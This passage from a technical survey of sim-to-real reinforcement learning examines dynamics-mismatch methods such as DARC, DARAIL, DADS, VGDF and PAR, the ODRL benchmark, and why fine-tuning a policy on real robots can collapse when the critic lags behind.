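This rules out effects that the simulator can never produce. If a robot can slide on the real floor but never on the simulated one, no simulated transition shows a slide, and correcting the reward cannot create one. Methods for that case have to get the missing experience another way. The simulator may, however, produce transitions that are impossible in reality. For example, if a simulated robot passes through a place where a real wall stands, DARC penalizes the transition.

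Full support is hard to achieve with a deterministic simulator, because each action in a given state has exactly one simulated result, and any real result that differs from it has zero probability in the simulator. Eysenbach and colleagues call this need for randomness in the source domain the main limitation of DARC, and suggest adding noise or combining several simulators. A randomized simulator would be one such combination.

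The second assumption is that the best policy for the target domain also does well in the source domain, and that its returns in the two domains differ by at most 2 · R_max · √(ε/2). This assumption rules out tasks where the best real behaviour fails in the simulator. The best policy for the simulator may still fail in reality, which is the problem DARC is meant to solve.

The proof needs a stronger assumption. Its third step requires the best target policy to be in the restricted set, and a policy can earn similar returns in both domains without being in that set. Guo and colleagues state the assumption this way, and consider it too strict when the dynamics differ a lot.

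The joint that moves by k·u shows the difference. Let k be 1 in the simulator and 0.8 in reality, and let random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affect both movements, so that full support holds. The goal is again to move the joint by 1, and the reward is minus the squared error. The right command for the real joint is 1.25. In the simulator it overshoots slightly and loses only 0.06 more than in reality, so its returns are similar in both domains. But the two movements differ by 0.2u on average, which makes the average correction −(0.2u)² / (2 × 0.1²) = −2u². DARC therefore maximizes

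−(1 − u)² − 2u²,

which is highest at u = 1/3. The real joint then moves only 0.27. Without any correction, the policy would have commanded u = 1 and moved it 0.8. Larger reward units would weaken the correction, but they could never raise the command above 1, because the correction always favours smaller movements and the weak joint needs a larger one.

Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in a gridworld whose source and target domains had different layouts. At four positions, important moves led to different squares in the two domains, but the squares were about equally valuable for reaching the goal. DARC penalized these moves so heavily that the agent never left the room it was in. Xu and colleagues propose comparing the long-term value of the two next states instead of their probabilities, so that actions are not penalized for harmless differences.

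### Gridworlds, broken joints and a wall

The first experiments mostly tested the case that suits DARC, in which something possible in the source domain is impossible in the target domain. In the simplest, an agent had to get from the top left of a grid to the bottom left, and an obstacle blocked the direct route only in the target domain. A policy trained only in the source domain headed straight for the goal and failed in the target domain. With DARC, the policy practised in the same unobstructed grid but learned to go around where the obstacle would be.

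A second example was an archer who practised outdoors in a crosswind and competed indoors. The best angle was 0.8 degrees to the left outdoors and straight ahead indoors. Eysenbach and colleagues trained the classifiers on 10,000 shots in each domain, then plotted the corrected reward for shots in the wind. It was highest for the shots that suited the indoor range. However, the plot summarizes the reward at each angle by log E[exp(reward)], which gives extra weight to the best outcomes. When they plotted the ordinary mean, which the algorithm maximizes, the result showed nothing meaningful. The researchers suggest that the mean may be too loose a lower bound on log E[exp(reward)]. A more direct explanation is that the wind's effect is about the same at every angle, so the average correction is nearly constant and cannot favour any angle.

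The main tests used four simulated robot tasks. In three of them, one joint of the robot received no power in the target domain:

- an arm with seven joints that had to reach a goal;
- the half cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane;
- the Ant, a four-legged walker.

In each case, the team disabled the joint whose loss most lowered the performance of a policy trained only in the source domain, which left plenty of room for improvement.

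The fourth task rewarded the half cheetah for running in either direction. Running backwards is easier to learn, but the target domain had a wall about three metres behind the robot. This task violates full support, because the robot can bounce off the wall only in the target domain. DARC still did well, probably because a good policy doesn't need to bounce off it. The result doesn't show that DARC would work if the source domain lacked transitions that a good policy needs.

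Policies trained only in the source domain did much worse in the target domain than policies trained in the target domain itself. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or exceeded the final performance of policies trained in the target domain, using 5 to 10 times less target experience.

That comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, fine-tuning the source policy, which did as well as DARC on the arm and the half cheetah with a disabled joint. DARC's clearest advantage over fine-tuning was on the Ant and the wall task. On the arm, ordinary training in the target domain also worked quite well when the algorithm made ten updates per step instead of one. Two methods that learn a model of the dynamics performed well on the arm and the half cheetah but poorly on the Ant, which supports the argument that classification is easier than prediction when the state is large. Each result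 comes from only three training runs.

Eysenbach and colleagues report that DARC worked best when the source domain offered many ways to complete the task and only some of them failed in the target domain. DARC can then choose a strategy that works in both domains.

### When the simulator is the broken one

Guo and colleagues reversed the test by disabling a joint in the source domain and leaving the target robot intact. For the Ant and Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the joint ignored 80% of commands instead of all of them, because the full fault made the difference too large to learn from. In a separate test, both robots worked normally but gravity was 1.5 times as strong in the target domain. The table gives average returns:

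| Difference between the domains | Robot | DARC in the source domain | DARC in the target domain | Best policy in the target domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint disabled in the source | Half cheetah | 6,995 | 4,133 | 8,543 |
| Joint disabled in the source | Ant | 5,197 | 4,280 | 6,183 |
| Joint disabled in the source | Walker2d | 3,896 | 2,669 | 3,899 |
| Stronger gravity in the target | Half cheetah | 4,897 | 653 | 6,894 |
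| Stronger gravity in the target | Ant | 2,170 | 1,587 | 5,320 |
| Stronger gravity in the target | Walker2d | 4,130 | 257 | 4,254 |

DARC's policy always did worse in the target domain than in the source domain, and under stronger gravity the half cheetah and the walker lost most of their return. More target experience did not help. The half cheetah whose joint was disabled in the source domain scored 4,133 with 20,000 target steps and 4,037 with 50,000.

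It matters which domain has the broken joint. If the joint is broken in the target domain, the policy can learn in the simulator to send it almost no command, and both robots then move alike. If the joint is broken in the simulator, commands to it have no effect there, so training may leave them at arbitrary values, which the intact target robot then carries out. The best target policy also uses the joint, so it does badly in the simulator, which violates the second assumption. Guo and colleagues add a stage in which a second policy learns to reproduce, in the target domain, the states that DARC's policy reached in the source domain. This raised the target return in all six cases.

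### A humanoid that stays upright

Simulators and real test sites often have different rules for ending an episode. A safeguard may end a real robot's episode as soon as the robot begins to fall, while a simulated robot can lie on the floor until time runs out. DARC can treat this as a difference in dynamics, because whether the episode continues is part of the outcome of each step.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested this with a simulated humanoid whose task reward was always zero. Source episodes lasted 300 steps even if the robot fell, while target episodes ended when it fell. Only the source domain therefore allowed transitions in which the robot continued after falling, and the correction penalized them. The policy learned to keep the robot standing for nearly the whole episode. With policies trained without the correction, the robot fell immediately because nothing rewarded standing.

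The researchers conclude that safety may emerge from DARC without a reward designed for it, though they did not design DARC as a safe learning method. The experiment supports the narrower claim that DARC can discourage behaviour that would trigger a safeguard present only in the target domain. If a fall had the same consequences in both domains, Δr would be zero and the policy would have no reason to avoid it, however much damage the fall did.

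The zero reward also made the test easy, because the policy gained nothing by falling. In a task that gives high rewards for risky movements, the reward could outweigh the correction, as it did for the wet patch when rewards were larger. Unlike a constrained Markov decision process, DARC sets no separate limit on the safety cost. It also does not protect the robot during training, because the classifiers learn about the safeguard from target episodes in which the robot falls and triggers it.

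All the target domains in these experiments, including those of Guo and colleagues, were simulated. The same is true of the main tests in *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark for this field. *DADiff* (Chen, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026), a recent method also tested on simulated targets, still allows 100,000 target steps alongside a million source steps. At the Open Ant's 0.12 seconds a step, 100,000 steps would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, whereas that robot learned to walk from scratch in about an hour. This comparison is rough because the robots and tasks differ, but target data that is small next to the source data can still take a long time to collect on a physical robot.

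## What if the simulator cannot produce what happens in the real world?

Suppose a robot can either take a gentle step, which moves it 2.5 cm on any floor, or push off hard. On the simulated floor its feet slip, and a hard push moves it either 2 or 4 cm with equal probability. The real floor is a rubber mat with more grip than any simulated surface. There, a hard push moves the robot 8 cm with probability 0.8, and 2 or 4 cm with probability 0.1 each. The reward is the distance moved in centimetres, so the average reward for a hard push on the mat is 7, nearly three times the reward for a gentle step.

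DARC adds log p_target − log p_source to the reward of each simulated transition. Both simulated outcomes of a hard push have a probability of 0.5 in the simulator and 0.1 in reality, so each gets a correction of ln(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6. This lowers the average reward for a hard push from 3 to 1.4, so the policy would choose the gentle step instead of the hard push it would have chosen without the correction. The correction for the 8 cm outcome would be infinitely large and positive, but that outcome never occurs in the simulator and so never affects training.

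More generally, suppose that the outcomes the simulator cannot produce have a total probability of m in the real world, and that the simulator gets the relative probabilities of the other outcomes right. Every simulated outcome then gets a correction of ln(1 − m), whatever the missing outcomes are. The correction would still be −1.6 if, in those 80% of cases, the robot fell and broke a leg instead of moving 8 cm.

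*Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support* (Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta, 2024) defines support as deficient when at least one transition is possible in the target domain but impossible in the source domain. The paper's bound on the difference in return between the domains has one term for mismatches among the transitions that both domains can produce, and another for the value of the target transitions that the source cannot produce. A reward correction can reduce the second term only by steering the policy away from actions that lead to those missing transitions, even if those actions are the best ones.

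### Imitating states instead of copying actions

Even if the simulator can produce every transition that occurs in the real world, correcting the reward can leave the policy suboptimal, because commands that produce a good trajectory in the simulator may produce a different one on the robot.

The imitation stage that Guo and colleagues add to DARC therefore copies states and lets the actions change. Their method, DARAIL, works as follows:

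1. Train a policy with DARC and record 20 of its trajectories in the simulator.
2. Run a new policy in the simulator, with one step in the target domain for every 100 simulated steps.
3. Use DARC's two classifiers to estimate the ratio ρ = p_target/p_source for each simulated transition.
4. Train a discriminator D(s, s′) to output a high value for the new policy's state changes, weighted by ρ, and a low value for the recorded ones.
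5. Update the new policy with the reward ρ·r + (1 − ρ)·(−log D), then return to step 2.

The term −log D is large when a state change resembles a recorded one. When the domains agree, ρ is 1 and the policy receives the ordinary reward. If a simulated transition is very unlikely in reality, ρ is close to 0 and almost all of the reward comes from imitation.

Guo and colleagues compared the two methods with 50,000 target steps each, on robots with a joint that was faulty only in the source domain:

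| Robot | DARC, return in the target domain | DARAIL, return in the target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 4,037 | 7,067 |
| Ant | 4,342 | 4,752 |
| Walker2d | 2,538 | 4,366 |

The Ant's gain is smaller than the variation between training runs. The improvements were larger when gravity was 1.5 times as strong in the target domain. The walker's return rose from 257 to 4,409 and the half cheetah's from 653 to 4,093.

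Imitation can also reduce performance. When gravity in the target domain was half as strong as in the source, DARC's policy for the Ant earned a reward of only 348 in the source but 2,058 in the target. DARAIL imitated the poor source trajectories and earned 990.

Unlike DARC's theory, DARAIL's does not require the best target policy to do well in the simulator, but it does assume that ρ never exceeds some finite number. For the 8 cm push on the mat, ρ is infinite, so the guarantee does not apply. DARAIL corrects the actions when the simulator produces the right trajectories, but it can't imitate a trajectory that the simulator never produced.

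### Stretching simulated data towards the target

Le Pham Van and colleagues try to fill the gap by changing the simulated data in two ways. Their method, DADS, first skews the data by sampling each stored source transition with a probability proportional to

(p_target / p_source)^(1/(1 + μ)).

With μ = 0, the sample follows the target dynamics as closely as the source data allow. Larger values keep it closer to the original simulator. With μ = 1, for example, a transition four times as likely in reality as in the simulator gets twice the weight. The best values were between 2/3 and 1. Performance dropped considerably at μ = 0, which the researchers attribute to a loss of variety in the sampled data.

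Skewing can't create an outcome, so DADS then mixes each sampled source transition with a randomly chosen real one:

λ · (s, a, r, s′)_source + (1 − λ) · (s, a, r, s′)_target.

DADS draws λ from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so most mixtures resemble one of the two samples being mixed. Mixing a simulated push of 4 cm with a real push of 8 cm at λ = 0.25 gives a push of 7 cm, beyond the simulator's range. Finally, DADS corrects the rewards as DARC does, using a second pair of classifiers to compare the modified data with the target data.

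The method mixes whole transitions because two robots with continuous states almost never take the same action in exactly the same state. But the average of a robot standing on its left leg and one standing on its right leg may be a robot with both feet in the air, and Le Pham Van and colleagues acknowledge that some mixtures will be impossible in the target domain. Skewing reduces this problem by making DADS less likely to mix in source transitions that could not happen in the target domain.

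DADS was tested on four simulated robots, with random noise added to each robot's next state. The noise distributions in the source and target domains had a large, medium or small overlap, which made 12 tasks. DARC's returns dropped sharply as the overlap shrank. DADS did better than fine-tuning in nine tasks, and better than training on target data alone in six. Leaving out the mixing step hurt performance most when the overlap was medium or small.

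However, these tests suit the method. If two random displacements are possible, one in between usually is too, so mixing them produces plausible data. When a foot either grips or slides, there may be no realistic outcome in between, and mixing the two could produce implausible data.

### Filtering simulated data by value

A simulated transition with the wrong next state may still be useful if that state is as good as the real one. Xu and colleagues prove that a policy's return in the target domain is at least its return in the source domain minus

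γ/(1 − γ) · E[ |E_source V(s′) − E_target V(s′)| ],

where V is the value of a state in the target domain and the outer average is over the states and actions that the policy meets in the source domain.

Their method, VGDF, uses this difference to select data:

1. Train several models of the target dynamics on real transitions.
2. For a simulated state and action, let each model predict the real next state, and let the critic estimate the value of each prediction.
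3. Fit a normal distribution to these estimates, and calculate how likely the value of the simulated next state is under it.
4. Keep the 25% of simulated transitions in each batch with the highest likelihood.
5. Train the critic on these and on the real transitions.

If the models predict next states with values of 9, 10 and 11, for example, VGDF is likely to keep a simulated next state with a value of 10.5 and reject one with a value of 4. Using several models matters because their predictions differ where real data are scarce, so the distribution widens and the filter accepts a larger range of values.

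On the rubber mat, the simulated pushes of 2 and 4 cm have much lower values than the models predict, so the filter tends to remove them. The critic then learns about hard pushes mainly from real transitions, including those of 8 cm. DARC could not learn about the 8 cm pushes because it uses real transitions only to train its classifiers. VGDF doesn't create the missing data, so the robot still has to try enough hard pushes on the real mat.

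Xu and colleagues tested VGDF on eight tasks in which the target robot had a restricted joint range or different limb sizes. Training used a million source steps and 100,000 target steps. On four tasks, VGDF matched or exceeded a policy trained for a million steps in the target domain. Fine-tuning did better than VGDF on two tasks. Training on unfiltered source data worked very well with restricted joints but failed with changed limbs, which suggests that filtering matters most when the dynamics differ a lot.

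Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation by Capturing Representation Mismatch*, keep all the simulated transitions but lower the rewards of those that don't fit the target. Their method, PAR, trains two networks on target data only. The network f compresses a state into a list of numbers, and g predicts the compressed next state from the compressed current state and the action. Each simulated transition then receives the reward

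r − β · [g(f(s), a) − f(s′)]².

The networks model only the target dynamics, so a simulated next state that doesn't fit those dynamics causes a large prediction error and therefore a large reward penalty. The critic also trains on real transitions, which keep their full reward.

PAR had the highest return on six of eight tasks like those in the VGDF experiments, and beat fine-tuning on seven. When the source domain was a fixed dataset instead of a running simulator, PAR came first on 17 of 24 tasks. In the most extreme case, a half cheetah with altered thighs, it scored 10,517, compared with 2,740 for the next best method.

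PAR can penalize transitions that the simulator gets right, because its prediction error can also be large when the networks were trained on few similar target transitions. The best β also varied between tasks, and finding it for a physical robot could take additional real trials.

### Learning from recorded real data

DARAIL, DADS, VGDF and PAR all run a policy that is still being trained in the target domain. An alternative is to learn from logged real transitions produced by a trusted controller or a human operator.

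*DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) combines a large source dataset with a small target dataset. It trains DARC's classifiers on both, corrects the rewards in the source dataset, and passes the data to an existing offline learning algorithm. Such algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded actions or lower the critic's estimates for other actions, because a critic can greatly overestimate an action whose result it has never seen. That precaution alone is not enough when the data come from two domains, because the source dataset may contain an action thousands of times, always with a result that the real robot can't reproduce.

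DARA was also tested on hardware. Liu and colleagues collected data from a four-legged robot with 12 joints, in simulation and in reality. They report that, with only modest amounts of target data, DARA consistently outperformed earlier offline methods in both settings.

H2O, a 2022 method unrelated to the humanoid control system of the same name, combines a log of real transitions with a running simulator. The critic learns from real transitions in the usual way and weights the error on each simulated transition by p_target/p_source, as *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (2025) describes. According to *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024), H2O also lowers or raises the critic's estimates for simulated data depending on how much the simulator's dynamics differ from the real ones.

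The weighting alone would solve the problem of the mat if the log contained hard pushes. Each simulated push has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With equal numbers of real and simulated pushes, the critic's estimate would be

(7 + 0.2 × 3) / 1.2 = 6.3.

This is below the true average of 7 but far above the 2.5 for a gentle step, so the policy would choose correctly. Without the weights, the estimate would be 5.

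According to *H2O+* (2023), H2O can be too conservative. If training has pushed the critic's estimates too low, they must be corrected before the policy can improve. Measuring the difference in dynamics is also demanding and prone to error. To make fuller use of the simulated data, H2O+ updates the critic with a less conservative mixture of offline and online learning.

Learning from a trusted controller's log avoids running unfinished policies on the robot, but if that controller took only gentle steps, the log contains no hard pushes. A classifier can still score a simulated hard push, but the score is an extrapolation, so the policy may miss a good action or choose one that topples the robot the first time it is used.

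A log also cannot confirm that the finished policy works. It may help estimate how well the policy will do in states like those recorded, but a new policy can reach other states, so its first full test still takes place on the machine.

### A benchmark with no overall winner

Each of these methods did well in its developers' own experiments, which used different tasks and different amounts of data. Lyu and colleagues built the ODRL benchmark in 2024 to compare such methods under the same conditions. It covers four settings, depending on whether an algorithm can collect new experience in a domain (online) or has only a fixed dataset (offline):

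| Source domain | Target domain | Methods included |
|---|---|---|
| Online | Online | DARC, VGDF, PAR |
| Offline | Online | H2O, and versions of VGDF and PAR that also imitate the source data |
| Online | Offline | H2O, and a version of PAR that also imitates the target data |
| Offline | Offline | DARA |

The benchmark has 80 walking and running tasks in which the target domain differs from the source in friction, gravity, the range of a joint or the size of a body part. Friction and gravity are 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times their source values. In another 18 tasks, the Ant has to cross a maze whose layout has changed, and in 24 more, a robot hand with stiffened or shortened fingers has to handle objects. Online methods can take a million steps in the source domain and 100,000 in the target domain. An offline target dataset has 5,000 transitions, or 10,000 for the mazes. On the Open Ant, 5,000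 transitions would take ten minutes to record.

Lyu and colleagues ran the methods on a selection of these tasks, five times each. No method was best on every task. PAR did best on walking and running but failed with the robot hand. VGDF also failed with the hand, possibly because it must learn models of the target dynamics, which is hard for a hand with 24 joints. Only DARC and a method that weights source data by p_target/p_source did comparatively well on the hand tasks. No method achieved a meaningful score in the mazes.

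A simple baseline, training the standard algorithm SAC on all the data as if both domains were one, did surprisingly well on many tasks. But Wen, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Representation for Data Filtering in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, say that merging the two domains' data degrades performance. Both findings can hold if the effect of merging depends on how the domains differ, as it did when Xu and colleagues left out their filter. Either way, a new method should beat this baseline before anyone credits its more complicated parts.

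Source data from an expert policy did not always lead to a better target policy than data from a weaker policy. When the target domain was offline, data from a random policy rarely led to a meaningful score, and some methods did poorly even with expert data. A policy's return in the source domain did not reliably predict its return in the target domain.

The exact ranking is dated, since researchers have published many newer methods. Lyu and colleagues also note that several kinds of difference may occur together on a real robot.

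### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods learn the target dynamics instead of just selecting or penalizing source data. HyMOPO, a forerunner introduced in the 2024 paper on biased offline data and imperfect simulators, predicts the next state by adding a learned correction f(s, a) to the simulator's prediction. The correction is trained on logged real transitions. For a hard push on the mat, the simulator predicts 3 cm on average and the correction would add about 4 cm. Methods that change only the command sent to the simulator can't predict the total of about 7 cm if no command makes the simulated robot move that far.

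*MOBODY* (2025) learns a model of the target dynamics from both datasets. It uses a separate network to convert each domain's actions, while the domains share a state representation and a rule for how that state changes. If a command u moves a joint by u in the simulator but by 0.8u in reality, the source network could convert u into an effective command of u, and the target network could convert it into 0.8u. Both domains could then share the rule that the joint moves by the effective command. The model would learn this rule from the large source dataset and would need only a few real transitions to learn the factor 0.8.

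The policy can then train in the learned target model, so it isn't limited to source transitions that resemble real ones. This matters because MOBODY, following ODRL, uses 200 source transitions for every target transition. But the method depends on the two domains sharing structure. If the real robot can get stuck and the simulated one can't, the source data contain no examples of getting stuck, and the few real examples may not be enough to learn from.

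*Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) proposes DVDF, a filter that selects source transitions by both how well they fit the target dynamics and how good their actions are. It uses both criteria because a random movement may have realistic dynamics but teach the policy nothing useful, and an expert movement may be impossible on the target robot. In a demonstration with a mixture of random and expert data, filtering by action quality alone selected mostly expert data despite the difference in dynamics. This worked better than filtering by dynamics alone, but DVDF worked better than either.

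DADiff, a July 2026 method by Chen and colleagues, uses a diffusion model to measure the mismatch in dynamics between the source and target domains. The model generates a next state by gradually removing random noise, and DADiff compares the intermediate steps for the two domains. A larger deviation between these steps indicates a larger difference in dynamics. One version uses the deviation to modify rewards, and another uses it to select data. Chen and colleagues prove that the deviation bounds how much a policy's return can differ between the domains, and they report better results than existing approaches.

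The target may also change again after training. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) presents DROCO, a method meant to handle both the difference between the datasets and later disturbances. In tests on four simulated robots, it did well under disturbances but was not the best method on every dataset when the target stayed unchanged. The researchers attribute this to a trade-off between performance and robustness, which domain randomization also faces.

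The target domains in DROCO, DADiff and *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are all simulated. The last of these again uses 5,000 target transitions per task. The researchers create the difference between source and target themselves by changing a friction coefficient, a joint or a limb. These tests can show whether a method copes with a large, known change, but not whether it copes with a real surface that behaves in a way no one thought to program.

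## Why can further training on the real system make a policy worse?

Fine-tuning updates a simulation-trained policy with data from the real robot. Performance often falls at first instead of rising, and sometimes it never recovers. In experiments on three robots, As and colleagues traced this failure to the critic and found settings of SAC, an ordinary algorithm, that avoid it.

### Why robots reuse old data

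A simulator can run thousands of robots at once, while a physical robot produces one step at a time. Sample efficiency, the improvement in the policy per step of experience, therefore matters most on hardware.

PPO, which uses only the current policy's experience, is an on-policy algorithm. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC store every transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer and draw random batches from it, so a single real step can contribute to many updates. Old transitions remain usable because the critic moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

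r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where only r and s′ come from the record. The action a′ is the one that the current policy would choose in s′. According to As and colleagues, reuse often makes learning about ten times as sample-efficient.

They performed 1,250 critic updates after each episode, or five per step for a 250-step episode. More updates extract more from the same data, but they can also amplify the critic's errors. *Physical AI* recommends on-policy learning for cheap simulation and off-policy learning for costly robot time, but warns that off-policy critics can be wrong about actions outside their data. *WoVR* (2026), which concerns large models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, calls on-policy fine-tuning impractical on real robots, but also notes that off-policy methods often lose performance during online updates.

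### How critic errors feed on themselves

Suppose a small race car has to stop in a parking space. In the simulator the tyres grip well, so braking late has a value of 10 and braking early has a value of 8. On the real floor the car slides, and the true values are 4 and 7. On the first day of real driving, the critic still estimates 10 and 8, so the policy keeps braking late.

Data from real slides corrects the critic's estimate slowly because the training target includes another estimate. Suppose the car has begun to slide and earns no reward on this step. The critic values the next state at 9, but its true value is 2. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 9 = 8.9 instead of 2.0, so even an update on real data moves the critic's estimate toward a wrong value.

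Meanwhile, the algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates. These may include braking even later, which the car has rarely done in simulation and never in reality, so the critic's estimate for it is an extrapolation. The new policy then takes the car into unfamiliar states, where the estimates are even less accurate. Data from those states enter the buffer and change what the critic has to fit, and the cycle repeats in what As and colleagues call the downward spiral.

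They reproduced the collapse in performance with a simulated race car whose dynamics changed slightly after pretraining. After each episode, they compared the critic's estimates with the rewards that followed. With standard SAC, large positive errors spread as performance fell. With their settings, most errors stayed close to zero and performance did not collapse.

### Letting the critic catch up

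For any given policy and replay buffer, there is a best-fitting critic, which As and colleagues call the equilibrium. Each critic update brings the actual critic closer to it. But the equilibrium moves whenever the policy changes, because a′ in the target changes, and whenever new data enter the buffer. The first real episodes move it a long way at once. If the algorithm updates the policy before the critic is close to the new equilibrium, it uses outdated estimates.

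The remedy is to let the two networks learn on different timescales, with a fast critic and a slow policy. Suppose that each critic update multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most q, a number below 1, and that the algorithm makes M critic updates before each policy update. If the distance was e at the start, at most q^M · e remains when the policy changes. As and colleagues show that the resulting error in the policy's weights, compared with an update based on the equilibrium critic, is at most

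β · C · q^M · e.

Here β is the policy's learning rate, which sets the size of its steps, and C measures how much an error in the critic changes the direction of those steps.

With q = 0.9, one critic update leaves 90% of the error, while 20 updates leave about 12%. The benefit of extra updates depends on how fast the critic learns. With q = 0.99, 20 updates still leave 82%, and reaching 12% takes about 210 updates.

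The difference matters more when errors feed back, for example when each policy update moves the equilibrium further away by 20% of the error that entered the update. With q = 0.9 and M = 1, the error grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 from one policy update to the next, or about 47-fold over 50 policy updates. With M = 20, the factor is 0.12 × 1.2, or about 0.15, and the error soon becomes negligible.

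This argument explains the failure but guarantees little for a particular robot. It assumes that critic updates always reduce the error, which may not be true for large neural networks. It also uses approximations that hold only near the equilibrium, and the move from simulator to robot can be a large change. Even at equilibrium, the critic can be wrong about actions that aren't in the buffer, because it must extrapolate their values no matter how well it fits the data.

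### More than 100 runs on three robots

As and colleagues tested their settings in more than 100 training runs on hardware, with three random seeds for each experiment. They used the cube-grasping Franka arm, the Unitree Go1 and the parking race car. Policies trained in simulation had fallen short on all three real robots. The car takes an action 60 times a second, and its episodes last about four seconds.

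| Robot | Steps per episode | Critic updates per step | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | 250 | 5 | 20 episodes |
| Unitree Go1 | 1,000 | 1.25 | 5 episodes |
| Race car | 250 | 5 | 5 episodes |

Delaying the policy updates had the clearest effect. The recommended version updated the policy once per 20 critic updates and used a lower learning rate for the policy than for the critic. In the comparison version, which updated both networks equally often and with the same learning rate, the policy did not improve on any of the three robots, even though both versions began with a warm start.

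This experiment changed the delay and the learning rate together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. In related simulated tests, the team lowered the policy's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001. With 20 critic updates per policy update as well, the policy changes about 600 times less per episode for gradients of the same size. Those tests covered four robots, including a humanoid, with changes such as a slippery floor or a soft ball in place of the cube. Learning became much more stable as M, the number of critic updates per policy update, rose from 1 to 20. The same happened with TD3, another off-policy algorithm.

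In a warm start, the robot runs the simulation-trained policy for several episodes before the algorithm updates anything, so the buffer contains real transitions when learning begins. Without a warm start, performance dropped noticeably on the Go1 and the race car, but the arm learned well either way.

Retained replay mixes older data into each batch. In four trials, As and colleagues first tested this method with real data. The first trial used only its own transitions, and each later trial also used data from the earlier ones. Old data made up half of each batch at the start and gradually fell to none. On all three robots, learning improved considerably as the amount of old data grew. This is useful to a laboratory that repeats experiments anyway, but the speed of learning in later trials depended on robot time already used in the earlier ones.

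Data from the simulator also helped, even without a warm start. Although these data have the wrong dynamics, they make the contents of the buffer change gradually, so the equilibrium moves in small steps that the critic can follow. But if they stayed in the buffer, the critic would keep fitting the simulator, so the team phased them out over five episodes. Starting with a larger share of new real data improved performance but made learning less stable.

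With the full recipe, which also carries over the optimizer's internal state from simulation, the arm reached an almost perfect grasping success rate after about ten minutes, including the time for resetting the robot and sending data over the internet. The race car parked faster and more precisely after 20 trials, and the Go1 became more stable. People returned the robots to a starting position after each episode and monitored safety.

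Other recent methods also give the critic a head start. *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* (2026) freezes the policy while the critic learns to evaluate it. *FORCE* (2026), which fine-tunes large robot models and was also tested on a real Franka arm, begins with a warm-up stage to prevent an early collapse. But freezing the policy may not always be necessary. In the simulated benchmarks of *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026), a new critic learned so quickly that letting it guide the policy during a warm-up lasting only 0.5% of the training steps generally improved later results.

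### Errors in the other direction

The warm start used by As and colleagues comes from *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which also describes a downward spiral, but with critic estimates that are too low. The policies in that paper came from offline learning, which often deliberately lowers the estimates for actions outside the recorded data.

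Once the policy starts choosing its own actions, it reaches states and actions slightly different from those in the recorded data, and the targets there include the critic's low estimates. If the true value of the next state is 8 and the critic gives 2, a good action with no immediate reward gets a target of about 2. The low values then spread to actions that the policy had rightly preferred, and it stops choosing them. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of two common offline algorithms fell almost to zero when fine-tuning began without the recorded data, and neither recovered.

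In these experiments, pretraining and fine-tuning used the same environment, so the spiral can occur without a change in dynamics. The policy only has to meet states and actions that its earlier data covered poorly. A move from simulator to robot usually changes the dynamics and also exposes the policy to such states and actions. Whether the critic's errors are positive or negative depends on how the critic was pretrained.

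Zhou and colleagues address this by collecting 5,000 steps with the frozen policy, discarding the old recorded data and continuing training with SAC. On a real Franka arm that had to insert a plastic block with pegs into a frame, success rose from 13 to 20 out of 20 attempts in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. SERL, which trains a new policy with the same recorded data in its buffer, had no successes after 50 minutes. In simulated tasks, keeping the old data made the start of fine-tuning more stable but slowed later progress, which is another reason to phase it out.

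A policy can also get worse when training uses no critic. *Shared Voxel-Map-Based Cooperative Indoor UAV Guidance with a Multi-Agent Soft Actor-Critic Controller* (2026) describes a drone policy that was fine-tuned to imitate the recorded actions of a cautious conventional controller flying the real drone. The policy performed best in the real world early in fine-tuning and tended to get worse with longer training. It probably overfitted to the small set of recorded flights and lost what it had learned in simulation. The researchers flew the best saved version instead of the last one, which is a sensible precaution for any kind of fine-tuning.

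### Keeping the values learned in simulation

A developer can also leave the simulator's estimates unchanged and use them as a guide, instead of helping the critic adapt. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* that a simulator can mispredict the effects of motor commands and still correctly identify which states are good. For example, a hammer has to swing towards the nail both in simulation and in reality, even if the real swing needs different commands.

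Their method takes the value function V_sim, which gives the expected return from each state in simulation, and replaces the reward on the real robot by

r(s) + γ · V_sim(s′) − V_sim(s).

The algorithm adds up this reward over only H steps. Most of the V_sim terms then cancel, which leaves

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) · r_(H−1) + γ^H · V_sim(s_H) − V_sim(s₀).

The last term depends only on the starting state, so it doesn't affect the choice of action. The policy therefore maximizes H steps of real reward plus the simulator's estimate for everything after that. With H = 1, it learns which action leads to the best next state according to V_sim. As H grows, the objective approaches ordinary fine-tuning.

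For the joint that moves by u in the simulator and by 0.8u in reality, V_sim is highest when the joint is at its target. With H = 1, the policy is trained on where the real joint ends up after each command, and it converges to 1.25, the correct command. DARC's reward correction had led to a command of only 1/3 because it penalizes actions whose results differ between the domains, whereas simulation-guided fine-tuning penalizes only bad results.

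The method works if V_sim is "improvable", meaning that in every state some real action satisfies

r(s) + γ · E[V_sim(s′)] ≥ V_sim(s).

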